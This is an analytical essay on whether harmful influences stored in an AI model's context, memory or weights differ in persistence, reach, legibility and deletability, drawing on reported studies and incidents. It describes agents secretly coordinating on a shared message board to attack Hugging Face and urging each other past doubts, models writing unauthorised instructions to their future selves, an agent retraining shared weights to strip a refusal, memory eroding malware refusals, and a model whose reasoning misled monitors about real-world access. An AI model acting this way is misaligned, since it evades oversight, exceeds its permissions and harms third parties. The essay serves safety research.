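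In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a case of models writing to their own later contexts. *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI found 27 summaries with unauthorised, jailbreak-like instructions in one training run of an unreleased model. The summaries allowed a long task to continue after the software had cleared the context, and at least one of the unauthorised instructions changed later behaviour. This shows that a model can use a summary to influence its own continuation. But such a summary serves one task, so it is working memory in Mallen's terms. The 27 summaries are not evidence that the models had long-term values or that the instructions reached other tasks.

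### The message board at OpenAI

A much larger case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI tested agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. An agent passes a task by retrieving a flag, a piece of data held in a program. OpenAI meant the tens of thousands of agents to work in isolation, but they installed software from the same internal repository. Any agent that could install a package could also leave text there for other agents.

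Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the repository as a message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part.

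Along with discoveries, stolen credentials and work assignments, the agents shared a false belief. Many already had a way to work out their flags, but they thought the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version did not. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this belief led many agents to continue attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the right answer. The belief came from a published paper and code that some agents had read, and agents then repeated it on the board. Some would have reached the same conclusion alone, so the board accounts for only part of the belief's spread.

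Agents also passed goals to each other. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it doubted whether it should run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system. Another agent then posted a go-ahead on the board with a six-minute deadline. A researcher told METR that the agents' training had included collaboration with other agents, which may explain why they accepted such messages as instructions.

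Information on the board also outlasted the agents that wrote it. When the software reset an agent, its memory returned to an earlier state, but its messages remained on the board. The founder of the board handed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and more computing budget left. The newcomer then coordinated hundreds of agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found 9 that had received assignments traceable to it.

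This information probably spread through context alone. OpenAI describes the July runs as evaluations, which ordinarily leave a model's weights unchanged, and agents could read one another's messages without any training. The habit of building message boards may instead have come from training. In May, agents began leaving notes for one another in the same repository during training runs. OpenAI found that the worst forms of unauthorised communication became more common during one run that contributed to the main model in the incident. It thinks the behaviour began as a generalisation from training in which agents were allowed to work together.

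The events after OpenAI cleared the first board fit this explanation, because deleting the messages did not remove whatever made the agents likely to write them. OpenAI took the repository offline on 5 July, and the rebuilt version contained none of the old messages. Testing resumed on 7 July. By the next day, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents that had trained while the earlier board existed had found a new way to leave notes.

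However, agents with impossible tasks and a shared repository might have invented a board without any relevant training, and OpenAI did not test a similar model without that training. OpenAI addressed both explanations by quarantining the main research model's weights and beginning to create more isolated test environments.

The board would rank below the private note by number of exposed sessions, with about 1,200 agent runs compared with 1,800 sessions. Yet the agents broke into another company's servers, and many of them ran for days. The session count is useful for comparing influences of similar severity, but here it would have understated the danger.

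METR's figures are approximate. Most of the transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so the investigators relied on AI agents to search and classify them, and the agents made mistakes. The message count is more reliable because it comes from a copy of the board.

### An agent that replaced its own model

In July the agents could write to a shared store of text. The security company Irregular tested what a coding agent would do if it could also change shared weights. In Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026), the coding agent loaded the same weights as an application that translated plain requests into an invented query language. TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* identifies the shared model as a Qwen model from Alibaba.

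The application initially scored 0% on the test queries. Irregular told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and, without mentioning training, asked it to make the system handle the queries correctly. The agent had access to the application's code, the weights, training tools and the means to deploy a new model. It decided that the model was the problem, fine-tuned it and deployed the new version. This changed the application and every later instance of the agent.

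Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had training tools and access to the weights, and less likely when there was an obvious fix in the application's code. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the files suggested it. They were less reliable at completing the whole update than at proposing it.

Irregular then tested whether such an update could also carry private information by planting six invented values in the training data. The new model could reproduce three of them (a fake access key, an email address and a home address) without seeing the original source. Anyone whose text ends up in the agent's training data can therefore influence the shared weights, even without permission to change them.

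In another test, the researchers first trained the model to refuse questions about certain fictional competitors. They then told the agent that the application was refusing too many questions, and the agent removed the refusal by training the model further. The test shows that a complaint about one application can lead an agent to remove a refusal from every service that uses the model. It is not evidence that agents seek to weaken safeguards, because the request practically invited the change.

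Irregular deliberately gave the agent all the access it needed. The results show what an agent may do in such a system but don't measure how many companies run one. If the application had used a frozen model, the agent could have changed only the surrounding software, and its repair would have affected only that application.

Being able to edit a model's weights does not guarantee influence over later sessions. In the preprint that The Rio Times describes, none of the model's edits to its own weights carried over to the next session. Eight reported sessions under one protocol produced three submitted edits and five withdrawals. Fan, Liu and their co-authors nevertheless want a person to approve every model created this way. In Irregular's system, that approval would have come before the new weights reached the application and later instances of the agent.

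## Whether the same material acts differently in context and in weights

An entry in a shared memory and a change to shared weights can last equally long and affect the same sessions. In its strongest form, the proposal is that only persistence and reach matter, so the two would then be equally dangerous if they contained the same material. This predicts that moving material from context into weights won't change what a model does with it.

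In a linear-attention layer, the same material must act the same way in context and in weights, because the layer returns the same outputs whether its matrix is temporary or a fixed part of the model. But developers usually put material into weights by fine-tuning, and a model fine-tuned on a text might not behave like the original model reading that text. Any difference would then come from how the material was put into the weights, not from storing it there. This distinction matters little for safety work as long as training remains the usual way to put material into weights.

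### An experiment that would decide the question

Suppose researchers have several hundred examples of an assistant giving reckless financial advice. One copy of a model has the examples in its context whenever it answers a question. Another is trained on them and answers with an empty context. The researchers adjust the number of examples and the amount of training until both copies give reckless answers to new financial questions equally often, say 80% of the time. They then ask both copies about unrelated subjects, such as loneliness or computer security, and count the harmful answers. The examples influence both copies during every question, so persistence and reach are equal.

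Without the matching step, a difference might only mean that one copy had learned more from the examples. The researchers also need two control copies, because a long context or a round of training can change a model's behaviour whatever it contains. The controls receive sensible advice of the same length and format, one in context and the other through training. Let *w* and *w*₀ be the rates of harmful answers to unrelated questions after training on reckless and sensible advice, and let *c* and *c*₀ be the rates with the same material in context. The effect of the medium is

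*D* = (*w* − *w*₀) − (*c* − *c*₀).

Suppose the rates are 20% and 5% for training and 12% and 2% for context. Then *D* is (20 − 5) − (12 − 2) = 5 percentage points. Values near zero across many models and kinds of material would support the strongest form of the proposal, and values consistently above or below zero would refute it.

The closest published studies each lack part of this design. Dennis and colleagues compared context with LoRA weights on the same conversations, but asked only about those conversations. Song and colleagues tested unrelated behaviour, but their trained model recalled fewer access codes than the same model with the right sentence in its context, so the two copies were not matched on the task.

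### Drawing conclusions from facts and learning patterns

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares how far a model generalises from the same data in context and after fine-tuning, without looking at safety. The experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that is now old. They started from a known weakness of fine-tuning. A model trained on the sentence "B's mother is A" often can't say who A's son is, but it easily can when the sentence is in its context.

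One of their datasets describes fictional celebrities in 3,600 short examples. For some of the celebrities, the name always comes before the description. In the test, the model is given one of these celebrities' descriptions and must choose the matching name from four options. The model was almost always right with the whole dataset in context, but after fine-tuning it was almost always wrong, which is worse than guessing. Whatever the description said, the fine-tuned model chose the names of other celebrities, which had appeared after descriptions in the training data.

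Context also did much better than fine-tuning on simple logic with made-up words. For example, the model had to conclude from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" that all troff are yomp. In a larger test, Lampinen and colleagues created 2,200 short articles about a hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects. They based it on real categories and relations but replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with made-up words. Context had a smaller advantage here on reversed facts and logical inferences, and almost none on categories about which the articles gave a single fact. The model read only an eighth of these articles in context, because it did worse with longer contexts, so the comparison if anything favoured fine-tuning.

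To improve fine-tuning, the researchers had a model read the training data in context and write out rephrasings, reversals and further inferences, which they added to the training set. The fine-tuned model then did as well as the one using context, and in many cases better. The gap therefore came largely from the form in which the training data presented the facts, which developers can change.

The same could happen with the false claim about `hmac.new()`. A model that reads the claim in context might conclude that a colleague's working program is broken because it calls the function, while a model trained on the sentence alone might never draw that conclusion. But the nightly pipeline that Dennis and colleagues propose turns each lesson into dozens of worked exchanges, which may teach the model some of the consequences too.

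Fine-tuning works better than in-context learning for learning patterns from many examples. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons conflicted partly because the two methods received unequal numbers of examples or training stopped too early. They tested 18 open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, on artificial languages. One language has a grammar that builds strings of digits from small blocks, where one block may be 987 or 87 and another 31 or 123. Each model received up to 1,024 strings, either through fine-tuning or in its prompt, and the researchers used each method's best result.

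Ghosh and colleagues scored them by checking whether a model gave new valid strings a higher probability than invalid ones, including near-copies with a few digits changed. They didn't compare the probabilities directly because adding a prompt or changing the weights can shift all of them for reasons unrelated to the grammar. Fine-tuning was better at recognising new strings from the same language, though context came close for some models. The two did equally well on different languages, and both succeeded only if the new language resembled the old one.

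Ghosh and colleagues also compared which strings each method made more or less probable. The patterns were similar while the models had only partly learned a language but diverged as the models improved. This is a problem for the strongest form of the proposal, because it suggests that two copies of a model can perform equally well on the material they learned and still differ elsewhere, and that the difference may grow as both improve. However, the experiment used strings of digits, so it is not direct evidence about harmful behaviour.

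### Narrow examples and broad misalignment

Safety researchers have studied emergent misalignment, in which a model learns a narrow bad habit and then gives harmful answers to unrelated questions, in both weights and context. Betley and colleagues first reported it in models fine-tuned to write insecure code. It can also arise from material in the context, with the weights fixed.

In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro eight examples of harmful advice about money or extreme sports, then asked it 64 other questions. In one version, the examples looked like the assistant's own earlier answers and ended with an empty space for the next one. In the other, the same answers appeared as excerpts from documents. The researchers repeated this with ten separate sets of examples for each subject. Another model scored every answer from 0 to 100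 for alignment and for coherence, and answers scoring below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence counted as misaligned.

Presenting the advice as the assistant's own answers, rather than as documents, raised the share of misaligned responses by 30.0 percentage points for finance and 31.6 for sports. In one example, Gemini was asked about loneliness after moving abroad. With the answer version, it recommended cutting off the person's social support to force them to adapt, while with the document version it suggested learning the language gradually and building a community. People who checked 320 answers without knowing which version had produced them found a similar gap.

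Some of the 64 questions involved money or physical risk, so Liu and colleagues also reported results for the 35 that did not. The last two rows of the table come from a separate run where the researchers told the model to continue in the style of the documents.

| What Gemini had in context | Misaligned answers, finance | Misaligned answers, sports |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice as the assistant's own answers | 28.6% | 31.4% |
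| Harmful advice as documents | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Harmful documents, with an instruction to continue in their style | 54.3% | 54.3% |
| Safe documents, with the same instruction | 0% | 0% |

In the first three rows, the harmful text had the same medium, persistence and reach, but the rate of misaligned answers varied from about 1% to 54%. Neither classification predicts this variation, because it depended on whether the model used the text as an example to follow or as information to consult.

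In another test, closer to an ongoing conversation, Liu and colleagues placed the harmful answers either in the assistant's earlier turns or in the output of a software tool. Without an instruction to continue in the same way, no more than 4.8% of answers were misaligned. With the instruction, the rate for Gemini rose by about 45 percentage points for both placements. For Grok 4.1, the rate was 35.2% for finance and 19.0% for sports when the harmful answers were in its own earlier turns, but below 2% when they came from a tool.

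GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 did not show the effect, and several smaller Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples. Most of these smaller models refused to go along with the examples or became incoherent. The effect was also weaker when the advice came from retrieved documents. Gemini gave some unsafe answers about the documents' subject when told to continue in their style, but only 4.5% of its answers to the full set of questions were misaligned, which was not a statistically significant increase.

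In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters on insecure code or on bad advice about medicine, money or sports. They then gave the models 822 requests from real chatbot users, chosen because a model could plausibly answer them harmfully. Another model rated how evil each answer was from 0 to 100, and its ratings correlated only moderately with human ones (about 0.6).

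The misalignment was less broad than its name suggests. Before fine-tuning, Li and colleagues recorded the model's activations for each request and measured how far they were from its average activations for the training prompts. The farther they were, the less evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. So a model trained on insecure code tends to misbehave most on requests that, before fine-tuning, it represented as similar to the coding tasks.

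The same paper contains the closest thing to a direct comparison of context and weights. Li and colleagues compared fine-tuning four models on insecure code with giving them, in context, either an instruction to be evil or eight examples of evil answers to general questions.

| Method | Average evil rating | Correlation between distance and evil rating |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | 27.7 | −0.75 |
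| Instruction to be evil | 49.9 | −0.08 |
| Eight evil examples in context | 17.5 | +0.43 |

Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a persona created by a prompt. But the table is weak evidence about the effect of the medium (context or weights), because the material also differed. The models with evil examples in context had never seen the insecure code, so there was no reason for their behaviour to depend on a request's distance from it. To isolate the effect of the medium, the researchers would have to put the insecure code in context, or fine-tune on the eight evil answers, and measure each request's distance from the material the model had received.

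The two papers can also be compared because both took their harmful financial and sports advice from datasets that Turner and colleagues published in 2025. Fine-tuning on this kind of advice made open models misaligned, while up to 128 examples in context had no consistent effect on the open models that Liu and colleagues tried. Weights may generalise further than context here, but the two papers used mostly different models, and those that refused to follow the examples hadn't picked up the narrow habit either. Without comparing models that have learned the narrow habit to the same degree, nobody can tell whether training spreads it more widely or just instils it more reliably.

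The rates also don't show that fine-tuning always has the larger effect. One of Li and colleagues' models, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1, gave misaligned answers to 4.5% of a standard set of questions after training on bad medical advice, far below Gemini's rate with eight examples in context. The questions and models differed, so the figures don't establish whether context or fine-tuning has the larger effect, but they do rule out treating misalignment from context as a minor version of misalignment from fine-tuning.

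Presentation matters in training too. When Li and colleagues compared advice with the same content rewritten as code, the less effective format produced 52.5% less misalignment on average. Adding a random token to the end of a question could also greatly change how evil a fine-tuned model's answer was, so the effect of what a model has learned in its weights still depends on the context. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad examples had different lengths. After the researchers evened out the lengths, further training could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. A matched comparison of context and weights would therefore have to use examples of the same format and length, or it might measure the effects of those features instead.

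### Agents that became less safe with fixed weights

In the experiments on emergent misalignment, researchers deliberately chose harmful examples. An agent can also become less safe through ordinary work. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this misevolution in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They looked for it in agents that improve themselves by updating their weights, their memory, their tools or the program that organises their work.

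For memory, the researchers used a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder, a model with 480 billion parameters. The agent worked through a standard set of software repairs three times and wrote down strategies that had helped. The researchers then asked it to write malicious programs, with and without the strategies in its context. With the strategies, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced a working malicious program rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. It neither refused nor succeeded on the remaining 25% of requests made with the strategies in context.

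The weights were identical in both conditions, and the strategies came from routine programming. Evaluating the weights alone would have shown an almost perfect refusal rate. However, Shao and colleagues compared the strategies only with an empty memory and did not test irrelevant text of the same length, so some of the drop in refusals might come from having any long technical passage in context.

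They suspect that agents rely on past experience without considering whether it applies. When they added an instruction to treat the memories as references and decide independently, the refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%. Liu and colleagues found a much larger effect when a system message marked the harmful text as untrusted evidence. Misaligned answers fell from between 40% and 56% to none in 105. These results point to a difference between context and weights. A developer can tell a model how to treat a passage in its context because the passage is still separate from everything else. Fine-tuning leaves no separate passage for an instruction to refer to, although an instruction may still restrain the resulting behaviour.

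In another experiment, Shao and colleagues gave seven models written histories of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. The histories made some questionable actions look successful. After reading one in which responses that reassured patients had earned good ratings, Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended deep breathing to someone who had been shot. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5, chose such actions in more than 60% of the 40 cases, and none of the models did so without the histories. Because the researchers wrote the histories for this purpose, the experiment shows that memory can mislead a model, but not how often it would in real use.

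Shao and colleagues also tracked a customer service agent with a growing memory. It behaved safely for dozens of simulated conversations, then suddenly became much less safe at around the 60th. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it seems to have learned that refunds earn good ratings. To study changes in weights, the researchers trained small Qwen2.5 models on coding problems the models generated themselves. The models' scores on a test of harmful requests declined gradually over 200 training steps, although the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful.

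The contrast between abrupt failure in memory and gradual failure in weights may reflect the size of each change more than where it is stored. A large weight update could be just as abrupt, and a memory that gains many small hints could change slowly. The two agents also ran on different models, did different work and faced different tests, and the sudden failure comes from a simulation with only ten test questions at each check. If the contrast does hold, regular checks would give warning of failure in weights but not in memory.

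One of their agents became less safe even though its weights did not change and it stored no experience. The agent was built on Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters, and software repeatedly redesigned the steps it followed to solve programming problems. The winning design generated three solutions and combined or chose between them. The agent's refusal rate for malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the final step favoured more detailed solutions, which could also be more harmful. The influence lay in the program around the model, which a classification by persistence and reach would include but one limited to context and weights would not.

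### What context may be unable to teach

Another objection is that context might not be able to convey some material at all. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that in-context learning probably recombines representations a model already has, while weight updates could form new abstractions. Andrej Karpathy, whom the essay cites, compares the model to a computer's processor and the context window to its working memory. In this analogy, notes are like software running on fixed hardware. Weight updates can also build on one another, because each one changes the system that learns from the next.

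A fixed processor with enough memory can run any program, so the analogy doesn't establish a limit. The proofs that context acts like a rank-1 weight change don't settle the matter either. They show how to convert any given context into a weight change, but not that some context can match each useful weight change.

Training can put a model into vastly more states than any single context can. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits, so a context of a million tokens carries at most 17 million bits, or about 2 megabytes. The weights of a model with 8 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, take up 16 gigabytes. But many of the states those weights allow produce almost identical behavior, and most are useless, so the difference in size doesn't show that context is too small for anything people need.

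The essay offers suggestive evidence from a test of Hope, an experimental model design in which some blocks keep updating their weights at different speeds while the model reads. The model had to learn two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. With ordinary in-context learning, it lost much of the first language once it began the second. With three levels of updating blocks, it did nearly as well as when it learned one language alone. This supports updating some weights during use, but not necessarily keeping the changes afterwards. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, and Hope's designers ran the tests themselves.

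Companies that develop trained memory make the broader claim. Morris argues that a model can read someone's documents without learning to use them. In a blog post about Tandon and colleagues' end-to-end test-time training, NVIDIA complains that models with huge context windows still repeat the same mistakes. But the post's main results concern prediction error and speed. They suggest that compressing context into weights is efficient, and they don't identify a task that a model with fixed weights can't learn.

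To support the reply that long contexts and good retrieval may be enough, the essay points out that aircraft fly without flapping their wings. Agents can also learn to manage their own context. Context-Folding, for example, trains agents to work on a subtask separately and bring back only a summary, which reduces the context they need at any moment about tenfold. The essay's author doubts that this will be enough, because context windows remain limited and finding the right item among millions of tokens is hard. Still, the reply is convincing for much present work, since coding agents already handle long projects with frozen weights and written notes.

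The capacity objection applies more to new abilities than to a loss of restraint. Qwen3-Coder already knew how to write malicious programs, so it needed no new abstractions to stop refusing requests for them. An agent might, however, need to master an unfamiliar branch of biology before it could do harm, and in that case a limit on what context can teach would also limit the danger.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* distinguishes bounded updates from unbounded ones, which can take a model arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested. The post associates the greater risk with updates that are both unbounded and hard to read, as weight updates often are. One reason is that the developer no longer chooses what the model learns from. Before release, the developer can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour, but an agent that learns on the job adapts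 to whatever the job rewards. The post compares this to people who are paid by the hour and become less honest about how they spend their time.

How much an influence can change a model's behaviour is separate from how long it lasts and whom it reaches. It doesn't depend only on whether the influence is in context or in weights, since a provider can limit the length of a memory file or restrict training to a small adapter. But these limits don't guarantee a small change in behaviour. Eight short examples were enough to make almost a third of Gemini's answers to unrelated questions misaligned.

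## What can be inspected, deleted and undone

A short memory file is safer than a long one partly because someone can read all of it. If the file contains the false claim about `hmac.new()`, its owner can find the sentence and delete it. Nobody can find and delete a claim that way in a matrix of 16,384 numbers. Two influences that last equally long and affect the same sessions may therefore differ in how hard they are to find and remove. They may also differ in whether anyone can reverse what a system did because of them.

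These differences count against the strongest form of the proposal, that only persistence and reach matter. They support the older division between context and weights only if people can read, delete and undo what is in context but not what is in weights.

### Reading what a model has stored

A text search finds the false claim in a memory file. In a KV cache, the claim is stored as lists of numbers, and a linear-attention layer merges those numbers with the rest of the context. In the earlier example, the additive rule produced a matrix with rows (2, 0) and (1, 3) from three pairs: the false claim, an unrelated fact and the correction. Two pairs would have produced the same matrix: key (1, 0) with value (2, 1), and key (0, 1) with value (0, 3). An inspector who has only the matrix can compute its output for any query, but can't tell whether the user ever changed their mind. Fine-tuned weights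 are even harder to inspect, because training spreads the effect of each example across many matrices.

The post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* associates the greatest risk with unbounded updates that people can't read. It favours storing what agents learn as text, even though agents can easily copy text. A filter can then check what an agent has kept, not just what it has seen, and a monitor (a program that watches for unsafe behaviour) can read the agent's memories as well as its reasoning. An agent that could read and write an opaque memory without producing any text could reason at length in a way no monitor could follow.

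Readability doesn't exactly follow the boundary between context and weights. According to the post, people may be able to interpret some weight updates, and some memory designs save activations that correspond to a particular piece of text. But people can't read the artificial tokens that Li, Zhou and Xu compute from a long document, even though those tokens are part of the model's context.

A reader can inspect plain text and still miss its influence on a model. Shao and colleagues tested a coding agent that refused far fewer malicious requests when its context included its own notes on routine software repairs. Someone who searched those notes for harmful content would probably have found none. An attacker could also feed an agent harmful material one piece at a time. According to the post on continual learning, this is much harder to detect than harmful material in a fine-tuning dataset,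 which a provider can filter all at once.

A model's written reasoning can also mislead readers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, kept writing in its reasoning that the internet it had reached was a simulation.

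In a later assessment, Anthropic tested whether monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught the incidents. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because its reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. Yet the text of the tool outputs contained evidence that the environment was real. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each output on its own, they judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in its reasoning in only three places, about 1% of its actions.

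Anthropic concludes that the model's context biased how it read new evidence. The researchers also paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Early on, it usually acknowledged that they might, but later it almost never did. After software summarized the context for the second time, the share of answers acknowledging possible real effects rose from near zero to about 40%. Part of the bias may therefore have come from accumulated text that the summary left out, rather than from any one sentence a reader could have flagged.

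Anthropic also examined the model's activations with two tools. One describes them in a paragraph of ordinary language, but its descriptions sometimes contain fabricated details. The other scores how closely they resemble the activations that typically precede a given word, and it works only for single words. Together, the results weakly suggested that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hopes that tools of this general kind could eventually check, after every update, whether the mechanisms behind a model's refusals are still intact, but current methods assume that the model doesn't change.

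Legibility is therefore another variable in a safety assessment. An influence that people can recognise is likely to last less long, because someone may notice and remove it. But an auditor who trusted context simply because it was readable would have been misled by Mythos 5's reasoning. It matters more whether someone who reads a stored item can predict what the model will do with it.

### Subtracting one token from a matrix

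The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says a document is easier to delete than a pattern in the weights, because removing the pattern requires surgical changes to the parameters, and "we don't know how to do this reliably". The matrix in linear attention is a useful test of this contrast because it's both a record of context and a set of weights.

Suppose the user wants to withdraw the correction from the additive matrix with rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). The correction was the third pair, with key *k*₃ = (1, 0) and value *v*₃ = (0, 1), so its outer product *v*₃*k*₃ᵀ has rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). Subtracting this restores the matrix that existed before the correction, with rows (2, 0) and (0, 3). Subtracting the false claim instead would leave rows (0, 0) and (1, 3), and the query (1, 0) would then return only the correction.

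The subtraction requires the deleted token's key and value, which a linear-attention layer normally discards. If the matrix also decays, the software must subtract only what remains of the token's contribution, because subtracting the original amount would remove too much. A provider could store the necessary numbers, but it would then be keeping much of the cache that linear attention was meant to replace.

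With the delta rule and a step size of 1, the correction overwrites the false claim and leaves rows (0, 0) and (1, 3). The old value, (2, 0), can't be recovered from this matrix, because an old value of (7, 4) would have left the same result. This helps someone who wants to delete the claim, but if the "correction" was the mistake, subtracting it won't restore the value it replaced.

With a step size of ½, the query (1, 0) returns (1, 0.5), which is half the old value plus half the new one. Someone who knows the new value, (0, 1), and the step size can therefore work out the old value:

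2 × (1, 0.5) − (0, 1) = (2, 0).

Here the update is reversible, but for the same reason the old information has not really been erased. Similarly, a backup lets an engineer undo a bad overwrite, but it also preserves whatever the overwrite was supposed to delete.

### Why later tokens keep the trace

Exact subtraction works for a single layer whose other inputs stay the same, but in a deep network those inputs change. Suppose that, before anyone deletes the false claim, a later token queries the first layer with (1, 0) and gets (2, 0). The next layer stores this output as a value under the key (0, 1) in an empty matrix, which then has rows (0, 2) and (0, 0). Subtracting the claim from the first layer doesn't change the second, so the query (0, 1) there still returns (2, 0).

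In this example, an engineer could find the copy and subtract that too. In a real model, a feed-forward network transforms the first layer's output before the next layer uses it, and the trace may affect the later token's key, value and step size together. The reliable method is to recompute every later token without the deleted one. The same applies to a KV cache. The software can remove the claim's own entries, but above the first layer, the entries for later tokens already reflect earlier text, including the claim.

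Deleting the false claim and recomputing the remaining text may still leave the claim's influence in the conversation. If the assistant chose `hmac.digest()` because of the claim, that choice is still in the text of its reply, which is processed again with everything else.

The software could also regenerate the replies. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) suggests a comparison of this kind, in which an evaluator replays a system's history without the deleted event and keeps the other inputs the same where possible. But the user's later messages responded to the original replies. A new reply might make the next message irrelevant, so it isn't always clear what the conversation would have been without the claim.

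### Notes that survive the original

Assistants with long-term memory often store far more than what a user told them. In a typical design, the software shows a model the new messages and some related memories, and the model writes new memories from both. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) reports that, in a test on long conversations, a model wrote 967 derived memories from 2,795 turns. Deleting only the message a user points to leaves the memories derived from it in place. A memory may also have taken the information from an older memory, so a search for memories written directly from the message could miss it.

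The storage software may hold further copies. Deleted database rows can remain on disk until something overwrites them, and backups keep older versions. One memory tool, mem0 2.2.1, copies the text of a deleted memory into a history table.

*AfterDeleteBench* (2026) tests whether a model can recover deleted information from such copies. The evaluator deletes the original record, confirms that it is gone and leaves an earlier summary in place. The results show that information can remain recoverable after exact deletion of its source. Software can also delete the summaries if it has a list of which ones came from the record. The benchmark supplies a complete list, so its results for this method are an upper limit on what a real system could achieve.

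Several research groups propose that memory systems track which information was derived from which. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) observes that current services let users delete prompts, sessions or individual remembered facts, but not everything a model derived from them. It proposes recording where each message came from, much as programmers' tools record which files were used to build another.

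Deleting an item is more complicated when other useful items depend on it. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) covers summaries, cached outputs and skills that an agent has learned from past work. Its method repairs the affected items and makes each one available only together with the repaired items it depends on. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes it as an open question whether tracking these dependencies works reliably across different memory systems.

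Many systems don't delete old memories. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), the dominant approach is to give them less weight over time. A search may then stop returning a false claim for ordinary questions but still return it for a question that closely matches it.

Other systems keep old memories on purpose. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* describes Kumiho, which saves every version of a memory and excludes outdated ones from normal retrieval. This lets an operator trace and potentially reverse a harmful edit, which could be valuable after an attack. But it doesn't satisfy a user who wants the information gone, because the information is still stored, as it would be in a backup of the matrix.

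The Oxford contrast is therefore too favourable to text. Deleting a document is easy, but it removes the document's influence only if no model has used it to write anything that remains. Text still has one advantage, because a person can sometimes recognise a derived note without any record of its origin.

### Removing what training put in

Researchers have a strict definition of successful deletion from trained weights, called exact unlearning. Let *A* be the training procedure, *D* the training data and *F* the part to forget. Because training involves randomness, it produces a distribution of possible models. An unlearning method is exact if its results have the same distribution as *A*(*D* − *F*), the models produced by training from scratch without *F*.

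Retraining a large model for every deletion request would cost too much, so most methods adjust the trained weights instead. Gradient ascent increases the model's error on the material it should forget, but this can also damage its other abilities. Another method, RMU, pushes the model's activations for that material towards a fixed random vector while keeping its activations for other material close to the originals. In Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, RMU reduced scores on questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity while largely preserving general knowledge.

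Those scores can understate how much knowledge remains. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an experiment on a model that had undergone unlearning to remove hazardous biological knowledge. The researchers altered the model's activations as it ran, without changing its weights, and its score on the biology questions rose to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. They concluded that existing methods mostly obscure knowledge instead of removing it. Fine-tuning on a small amount of other data can also quickly restore such knowledge.

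The right context alone can sometimes bring back unlearned knowledge. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) warns that this can happen when a model responds to feedback or earlier conversation, so tests with single questions may overestimate how much a method removed. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) cites studies in which rephrasing a question or translating it into another language revealed the information. An influence in the weights can therefore seem to have ended because nobody has supplied the context that reveals it.

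These results largely support the Oxford essay's pessimism about shared weights. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey from the same month as the essay, concludes that selective forgetting is possible but that current methods are immature. Most sacrifice some practicality, completeness or robustness.

But some influences in weights are easy to remove. If a provider keeps a user's lessons in a separate LoRA adapter, it can delete the adapter without changing the original model. If it trains the adapter from scratch each time, as Dennis and colleagues did, it can also delete a single lesson exactly. For example, it could remove the false claim about `hmac.new()` from the saved transcripts and repeat the nightly training. This would not remove anything already in the original model.

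Shared weights that change continually, like those of Cursor's Composer, are harder to repair. Restoring a version from before a harmful update loses everything useful the model learned afterwards. How easily a developer can delete an influence therefore depends on whether they kept it separate and can rebuild what came later. Either condition can hold or fail for context as well as for weights.

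An evaluator can include much of this difference in the persistence horizon by measuring how long an influence lasts when someone tries to remove it. Suppose a note and a trained-in belief would each last 180 days if nobody intervened, and a user reports both on day 10. If the provider deletes the note that day but needs 30 days to retrain and replace the model, the note lasts 10 days and the belief lasts 40.

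Xu and colleagues define a successful removal in a way that fits this approach. For every path *p* by which the information could affect the system, every access or attack condition *a* and every test time *h* after the removal, the remaining influence *V* must satisfy

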